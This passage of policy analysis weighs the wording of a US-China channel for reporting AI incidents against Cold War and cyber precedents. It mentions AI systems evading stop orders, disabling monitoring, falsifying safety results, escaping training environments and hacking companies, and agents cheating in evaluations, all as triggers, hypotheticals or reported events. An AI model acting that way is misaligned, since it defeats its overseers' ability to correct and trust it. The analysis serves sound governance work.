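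The leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. If either government has published an outcome, it has attracted little notice. The known results are Trump's remark about guardrails and Bessent's about military decisions, neither of which answers any of the four questions above.

### What Washington and Moscow named in 1971

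The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1971 they met in Washington to sign the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which covers some of the occasions for using the hotline. The agreement is a few pages long, and four of its articles specify what should prompt a message or a precaution.

| Article | What has happened | What the government must do |
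|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Notify the other side immediately and try to make the weapon harmless |
| 3 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference | Notify the other side immediately |
| 4 | A planned missile launch will go beyond national territory toward the other country | Notify the other side in advance |
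| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to avoid misinterpretation; it may also inform the other side or ask it for information |

Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so each government kept some discretion. But an officer could compare a report from a missile base with the list and know roughly what to do.

Two features of the agreement carry over well to AI. First, it did not require anyone to know the cause of an incident. It covered an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained" incident, which could be a broken switch, an officer acting without orders, or something nobody understood. Second, it covered some events that had done no damage. Unidentified objects on a radar screen may turn out to be nothing, and a planned missile test harms nobody if everyone knows that it is a test.

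Other features do not transfer well to AI. Governments own their nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most frontier models, so Washington can pass on only what a company has told it. Each superpower could also see many of the other's launches on its own radar, which made it risky not to report one, but Beijing cannot see a model misbehave inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

The Chernobyl disaster showed how much that matters. When the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, Moscow admitted the accident only two days later, on the evening after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The 1971 agreement covered weapons, not power stations, but an international convention on early notification of reactor accidents followed within months. Other countries could not detect a flawed AI model the way Sweden detected Chernobyl, because the model emits nothing they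 can measure.

### Triggers for an AI channel

A list in the style of 1971 might have six entries. Neither government has proposed it.

| Trigger | Would it catch a misaligned system that has done no visible harm? |
|---|---|
| An AI system enters or attacks computers in the other country without authorization | No, the harm has begun |
| A frontier model's weights leave its developer's control, whether a thief or the model itself copied them | Only once the model escapes |
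| A system evades an order to stop, disables its monitoring or falsifies its records, even inside a laboratory | Yes, if somebody notices |
| A released model shows a dangerous behavior that its tests did not reveal | Yes, if somebody notices |
| A developer withdraws a frontier model, or suspends its internal use, for safety reasons | Yes, if the developer acts |
| A developer plans a hacking test on a system with access to the public internet | No, but the warning comes before anything can go wrong |

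The last entry is modeled on the rule on missile launches. A hacking test with an open internet connection is a little like a missile test aimed in a neighbor's direction, in that it is probably harmless but the neighbor would want to know about it. The British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project had such a connection. The notice would need to give only the dates and a number to call, not the model's name or abilities.

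The entry on suspension is useful because it depends on a human decision instead of a judgment about a model's intent. Engineers may argue for months over whether a model deceived them, but it is clear whether the company stopped using it. But a company might keep a suspect model running to avoid triggering a report. Governments could reduce that temptation by keeping these reports confidential and attaching no penalty to them.

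Suppose engineers at an American laboratory discover that a model has been secretly altering the results of safety experiments. It has not attacked anyone, and no customer has used it. Under Bessent's September formula, an official would have to argue that the discovery could affect national security, and under his November formula, that it was serious. Under the list above, the falsified records would be enough to justify a report. The first message could be four lines long, giving the kind of event, the date, whether the model has left the laboratory, and what other developers should look for.

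Washington would dislike sending that message, because it would be telling its main rival that one of the best American models was unreliable, and perhaps hinting at a weakness that hackers could exploit. The best argument for sending it is that developers in both countries use similar training methods, so the same fault may be in Chinese models, which American companies and hospitals also use. A general description of the fault would help Chinese engineers look for it without telling them how to exploit the American model.

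The deadlines should differ too. An attack that crosses a border calls for a message within hours. A finding inside a laboratory could reasonably wait a week or two while engineers confirm it, since an unreliable warning would make the next one easier to ignore.

Governments can't report a misaligned system that nobody has noticed, whatever is on their list of incidents. Detecting one requires earlier testing. Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would make the channel more useful by giving governments more to report, but it would also bring the talks much closer to regulation, which Trump resists.

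### A channel needs no theory of causes

The word "incident" is useful because officials can report one before they can explain it. When an unknown program starts shutting down pumps at a Chinese port, they will not know in the first few hours whether it belongs to a foreign army, a criminal gang or a laboratory that has lost track of its agent. They would have to identify a gang before using a protocol on non-state actors, or diagnose the model before using a text on misalignment. With a channel for incidents, Washington can call to say that an American agent has escaped and that nobody ordered the attack, and tell Beijing which addresses to block. That could prevent the misunderstanding Bessent described, even if both governments turned out to be wrong about the cause.

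The wording therefore covers misalignment, although neither text mentions it. It also does not require either government to admit anything about AI in general, which helps explain why the two could announce the channel within a day of each other while disagreeing about what to call the technology. Sedensky reported that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow.

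But the channel works best for events that the other side would discover anyway. If an American agent damages a Chinese port, Washington gains by calling first, because Beijing will find out. Washington gains little by reporting that an American model sabotaged research in an American laboratory, since Beijing would probably never know. The incentive to report is therefore weakest when misalignment has done no visible harm and there is still time to correct it.

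A call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that believes it is the victim may see a call as an attempt to manage its reaction, and may doubt that the agent acted by itself.

Routine use would help with both problems. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour, so they know the line is broken if a message fails to arrive. The AI channel could carry a short monthly message in which each government reported either a number or "none" for every trigger on an agreed list. A government can now keep quiet about an embarrassing finding without lying. With a monthly message, an unwilling government could still hide the finding, but it would have to write "none" and risk a journalist, whistleblower or foreign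 intelligence service discovering the lie.

Some Chinese commentary leaves room for reports of this kind. China Economic Net's article calls for the two countries to agree on how to handle 突发隐患, hazards that suddenly come to light. An 隐患 is a danger that is present but has not yet caused an accident, such as a cracked gas pipe. If the drafters added 隐患 to the Chinese text and "hazards" to the English one, the two countries could use the channel to report a danger before it caused an accident.

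### How the September wording scores

Read plainly, the channel for "AI incidents" covers cases A and B.

An official would readily call the hospital attack in case A an AI incident, and each government would have a reason to warn the other that the model was in criminal hands. The official could also report the agent's attack in case B immediately, whatever the reason for it and whoever the victim was. No other wording so far covers both cases by itself.

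The word "incident" does not quite cover case C. A model that behaves differently after release may be dangerous, but an official would probably wait for it to do something before calling that an incident. "Unintended behavior" fit this case better because it describes the change itself. "Incident" fits case D even less well, since flaws that pass from one model to the next inside a laboratory may never produce an event that anyone can date. In case E, the officer cannot check his system's recommendations, but there is no incident until he approves a strike on the wrong building, and by then the two armed forces may be using their own crisis line.

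The word "risks" in the dialogue's subject adds nothing to the score. On a generous reading, all five cases are risks, so a delegation could raise any of them, but the word gives it no more reason to raise the flaws in case D than to raise faked videos or unemployment.

The six triggers would add case C, because they include dangerous behavior that tests had missed. They would also add case D, through falsified records or a suspended model, as soon as somebody at the laboratory noticed the flaw. They would still miss case E, because an officer who approves everything produces no falsified record, escape or suspension, and the system appears to be working.

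## Whether a narrow wording leads to a broader agreement

The September agreement would cover much more if the two governments added a list of triggers, or just the word "hazards". People who favor narrow wording generally expect such additions to come later, once officials know one another and their meetings have produced results. Others fear that the governments will never expand the first version.

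### Stepping stone or substitute

On the hopeful view, a modest text creates contacts, a shared vocabulary and some trust, which help officials agree on more later. MacCarthy and Schonander would add red lines and release restrictions to their technical exchange "only after a gradual process of confidence-building". Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit but thought talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy, and that the two countries had to build the foundation for worldwide measures such as better security at biological laboratories. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) called for a "habit of talking".

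The opposing view is that a narrow text satisfies the demand for action, assigns the subject to agencies and experts chosen to handle only the narrow version, and leaves no one responsible for misalignment. Few people make this whole argument about the US-China talks, but several make parts of it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons encouraging, but argues that it "overshadows" the harder problem of AI elsewhere in the command system. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress warned that key groups might never take up the idea of slowing frontier development unless a government at least named it as a possibility. If that is right, people stop preparing for a subject when leaders leave it off the agenda.

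Nuclear testing is an example of what the pessimists fear. In 1963, after years of protest about radioactive fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty's preamble named an end to all tests as the goal. But underground tests produced far less fallout, the protests faded, and both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. An optimist can fairly reply that without the 1963 treaty, many of those later tests might have taken place in the open air.

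Erica Lonergan (2026), in her November essay *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, because they restrain neither country's AI development and come with no enforcement or verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that let rivals see more of what the other is doing, which makes an accidental conflict less likely. By that standard, the channel could succeed without ever expanding, so her essay doesn't fit neatly on either side of this question. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also values talks for their own sake, because they show Washington what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. That exposure gives Beijing as good a reason to say little as it gives Washington to attend.

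A misaligned model inside a laboratory is not a misunderstanding between two armies, however. Anyone who wants the talks to reach it eventually is relying on three premises:

1. The channel survives bad relations.
2. Its remit can grow.
3. It grows in time to matter.

### When Beijing does not pick up

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how crisis lines between the two countries have worked since the 1990s. In 1999, a year after the two governments announced a telephone link between their presidents, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, neither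 the American defense secretary nor the top American general could reach his Chinese counterpart. The defense line did work in the fall of 2020, when General Mark Milley assured a Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silences. One is that Beijing suspects crisis lines are "seatbelts for speeders" that make Washington readier to take risks near China. Another is that Chinese officials dare not speak to a foreign government until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The first reason is weaker for AI, since China is also taking risks with it. The second applies fully, because an escaped agent can copy itself many times while a duty officer waits for instructions. One remedy they discuss is a text-only line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message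 without answering it. That would suit AI warnings well, since the most useful part may be a list of addresses to block.

A narrow agreement can lead to a broader one even if it fails during a crisis, as long as the two sides return to it afterwards. Their record of returning is better than their record during crises. Freeman and McFarland find that China has routinely returned to negotiate once a crisis has passed. The presidential phone link came out of talks that followed a 1996 confrontation over Taiwan.

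In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as their model the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. China canceled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not return to them until April 2024. The forum survived, but it lost twenty months, which is a long time in AI.

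The AI talks have passed one small test. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centers, AsiaOne reported. Three days later, Xi still called for US-China coordination on AI safety. Harder tests may follow, since analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the détente. Cold War precedents also call for caution because, according to the Stimson Center, Washington and Moscow reached their agreements while relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly equal, and neither condition holds between Washington and Beijing.

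The first premise therefore holds in a weak form, because contacts lapse and then resume. The second premise is harder to support. Godek and Elmgren say some dialogues last because they have regular meetings, practical value to both sides and a narrow scope. If a narrow scope helps a dialogue last, widening it puts the dialogue at risk. Their own design avoids much of this risk by including four functions from the start: agreeing on definitions, exchanging routine information, notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. The two governments would then phase these in.

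### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Xi's previous state visit to Washington, in September 2015, also produced a narrow promise about a dangerous technology. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*.

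Under this limit, a government hacker who stole jet engine plans for a state-owned aircraft maker would break the promise, but one who stole them for the air force would not. That summer, Washington had disclosed that hackers had taken the personal records of 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. The promise did not cover that theft either, because it was ordinary espionage of a kind the United States also practices.

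Even so, Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* noted that Beijing appeared to accept, for the first time, Washington's distinction between commercial and national-security hacking. The two sides also promised a high-level dialogue in which officials could review allegations, and in 2016 they opened a hotline on cybercrime. EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* found no new policy in the commitments but welcomed them as an "umbrella" for practical steps. This was the stepping-stone argument, applied to an arrangement very like the one of 2026.

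Break-ins did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that the number of networks they compromised had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But in the three weeks after the promise, a rival company, CrowdStrike, caught hackers it linked to the Chinese government trying to enter the systems of seven technology and drug companies, starting the day after the promise was made.

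In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks were still far less frequent than before it. In December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign, some of it after 2015, against more than 45 technology companies and several government agencies.

Specialists disagree about how much of the fall the promise caused. FireEye's figures began to drop in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking that May, and SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* said the threat of sanctions had rattled Beijing. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers. Some of the work may have passed to quieter groups at the Ministry of State Security,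 in which case FireEye saw fewer break-ins partly because the hackers had become better at hiding them. The relapse is just as hard to explain. The trade war may have removed Beijing's reason to keep the promise, or it may have made Washington more willing to accuse Beijing of breaking it.

The promise spread to more countries but did not broaden in scope. Two months after the summit, the G20 leaders adopted almost the same words, which Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls a landmark in cyber diplomacy because so many economic competitors had signed up. Their support was of some use when the United States brought charges in 2018, because Britain could protest that China had also broken its promises to Britain and the G20.

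But the governments never extended the promise to other kinds of hacking. In 2023, American officials and Microsoft exposed a Chinese group, known as Volt Typhoon, that had entered the networks of American ports, utilities and telecoms, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. This alarmed Washington more than stolen blueprints did, but the 2015 wording didn't cover it because the group hadn't taken trade secrets.

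The 2015 case therefore shows that a narrow text can gain many signatories without expanding to cover new subjects. It does not show that the narrow text prevented a wider one, since Washington had its own spying to protect and probably did not want one. An AI agreement would also be harder to monitor. Private companies noticed the relapse after 2015 because they could count break-ins on their customers' networks, but no outside company can count how often a model misbehaves inside a rival country's laboratory.

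### From nuclear weapons to "major" operations

The record since 2024 gives more support to the view that a narrow wording leads to a broader agreement. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, agreement on human control expanded in two years from the decision to use nuclear weapons to every major military operation, and survived a change of US president 65 days after the Lima meeting. The vocabulary also lasted. Lonergan thinks the line on human control in China's account of the September summit echoes the 2024 language.

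The nuclear statement did not necessarily lead to the wider understanding, however. It set up no working group and set no date for another meeting, so it left later officials little beyond its wording, and the official silence on AI continued until 2026. Then the technology changed. Chow reports that concern rose at high levels in both capitals after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the presidents agreed on a dialogue the following month. They would probably have done so even if Biden and Xi had never made the nuclear statement.

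The contacts and shared vocabulary that the optimists hope for came largely from unofficial meetings. Xiao and colleagues describe experts at these meetings discussing subjects from loss of control to biological risks. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began five years before the nuclear statement and continued while the governments were silent.

The statement does not seem to have ended the demand for action, though. American and Chinese specialists kept proposing ways to extend the statement, which counts against the pessimists' view.

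It is more worrying that the governments extended human control from one kind of military decision to more kinds without moving any closer to asking what an AI system is trying to do. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was fairly easy to widen. Misalignment in commercial laboratories is closely tied to competition, so an agreement that covers it may be harder to reach.

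### Two institutes change their names

If narrow wording pushes misalignment aside, the effect should be visible in organizations that have already replaced a broad name with a narrower one, as two did in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team on criminal misuse. In June, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks".

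The table lists the main published work of each that bears on misalignment, along with some of its other output for comparison.

| | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tests of how well models act on their own (May 2024); a sketch of how a developer could show that it can contain a model it does not trust (January 2025) | Tests of whether models can copy themselves (April 2025); an alignment research agenda (May 2025); a £15 million fund for alignment research (July 2025); an exercise in detecting models that hide their abilities (December 2025); the investigation of Mythos 5 (October 2026) |
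| United States | Draft guidelines on misuse (July 2024); tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models with the British institute, mainly on biology, hacking and software (late 2024) | Tests of DeepSeek's models (autumn 2025); a study of agents that cheat in evaluations (late 2025); a request for public comment on the security of AI agents (January 2026) |

AISI continued its work on misalignment after "safety" in its name was changed to "security", and has published considerably more on the subject since. The new name is unlikely to be the reason for the increase. The institute was barely fifteen months old and still hiring when ministers renamed it, and there was much more misbehavior to study in later models.

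The American institute had published little on misalignment before its mission changed, so the change displaced little work on the subject. Since then, it has addressed misalignment under other headings. Its 2026 request for comment treats a model that pursues misaligned objectives as a threat to the security of the computers it runs on, even if no attacker has tampered with the model. The change of mission shows more clearly in the attention CAISI now gives to comparing Chinese models with American ones. That may make Beijing less willing to exchange test methods with its engineers.

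These two cases suggest that people and money matter more than names. Britain kept its alignment researchers and gave them more money, and they continued to work on alignment under the new name. An agreement between governments has no such staff unless somebody appoints them. If a Treasury official has to decide what "incident" means, no alignment researcher will be there to suggest a broader reading, and a Chinese official would be entitled to object to such a suggestion.

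The pessimists therefore have a stronger case about agencies than about wording. The September exchange took place within trade talks, and two months later there was still no public announcement of who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes reported. No agency is responsible for misalignment yet, but this also means that the job has not gone to the wrong one.

### How long widening takes

Past agreements have widened at very different speeds.

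| First step | Later step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1963: Washington and Moscow agree on a hotline | 1971: they agree on some of the events that call for its use | 8 years |
| November 2014: Washington and Beijing agree on rules for encounters between warships | September 2015: they add rules for encounters between aircraft | 10 months |
| September 2015: Obama and Xi make their promise on commercial hacking | November 2015: the G20 adopts it | 2 months |
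| November 2024: Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear decisions | November 2026: Bessent reports an understanding on major military operations | 2 years |

The rules for ships and aircraft are the best evidence for the second premise, because the same two governments deliberately and quickly widened the scope of a text. They also show how little a wider text can achieve. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

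Even two years may be too slow for AI. In May 2024, when the Geneva talks took place, Britain's institute reported that the models it had tested could manage short software tasks but could not plan and carry out longer ones. By the time Washington and Beijing agreed on a new dialogue, Anthropic had announced Mythos. Welch recounts that two months later, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The technology discussed in Geneva had changed greatly before the delegates' successors met. A Lawfare article proposing an AI hotline on the Cold War model had already called for measures flexible enough to keep up with increasingly capable models.

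If the next widening also takes two years, it will arrive in late 2028. Before then, laboratories may well hand most of their research to their own models (case D), which the September wording does not cover. The third premise is therefore the weakest.

The best reason for hope is that governments move from narrow to broader agreements faster when they are frightened. The presidents agreed on a dialogue about a month after the Mythos announcement, and on a channel about two months after the July break-outs. If governments widen agreements mainly in the weeks after a frightening event, having good wording ready matters more than building confidence slowly. Waiting for such an event is still risky because it may itself be the disaster, as Freeman and McFarland warn about crisis lines in general.

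### Drafting a text that can grow

Drafters can make an agreement easier to widen later by including a review clause, which obliges the parties to reconsider the text by a fixed date. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, initially required governments only to halve the use of five chemicals and freeze the use of three more. But it also obliged them to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, in light of new science, and allowed them to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they decided to phase out the original five by 2000. The test ban's preamble stated a more ambitious goal but set no date.

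The ozone negotiators had a great advantage because chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell, whereas an AI laboratory that finds its best model misaligned may have nothing to replace it with. A four-year interval would also be far too long for AI. Six months would be more sensible, and seems realistic for two presidents who are about to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

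Another device is the phrase "including but not limited to", which Chinese contracts also use (包括但不限于). It lets drafters give examples without closing the list. The choice of examples still matters, because lawyers tend to read a general word in the light of the particular ones beside it. If the text mentions "AI incidents, including but not limited to theft, fraud and terrorism", officials will soon take "incidents" to mean crimes. At least one example should involve a system that nobody misused:

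> The two sides will notify each other of serious AI incidents, including but not limited to theft of advanced models, attacks by criminals, and harmful actions by an AI system that neither its users nor its developers requested.

A president could sign that sentence without using the words "misalignment" or "loss of control". Those words can go into a technical annex, where specialists define them in both languages and update the definitions without asking the leaders to sign again. The rules for ships and aircraft grew through annexes in this way. An annex could specify that "AI systems" includes models a developer uses only internally, and that 事件 covers a finding in a test as well as an attack. Negotiators would have to decide in advance who may amend it. The annex will be as hard to widen as the main text if every change needs a president's approval, but a cautious government will not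 sign if engineers can change anything.

These devices help only if someone is responsible for using them, so the text should also name an office on each side. CAISI is the natural choice for Washington, despite its work on Chinese models. Beijing could choose the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Andrew Yao helps lead. The Treasury and Vice Premier He Lifeng could continue to lead the overall dialogue.

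Wary officials could object to each device. Those in Washington may see a review clause as the "drift toward global governance" that Kratsios has ruled out, and those in Beijing may see an open-ended list as an invitation to ask about open-weight models. Drafters can answer both objections by requiring the two sides to hold the review while leaving either free to refuse any change. A government could still skip the meeting or send someone with no authority to agree to anything. An expiry date would put more pressure on both sides, but it might end a working channel during a quarrel about tariffs. A milder penalty would be a duty to publish, after each review date, either the revised annex or a single line stating that no review had taken place.
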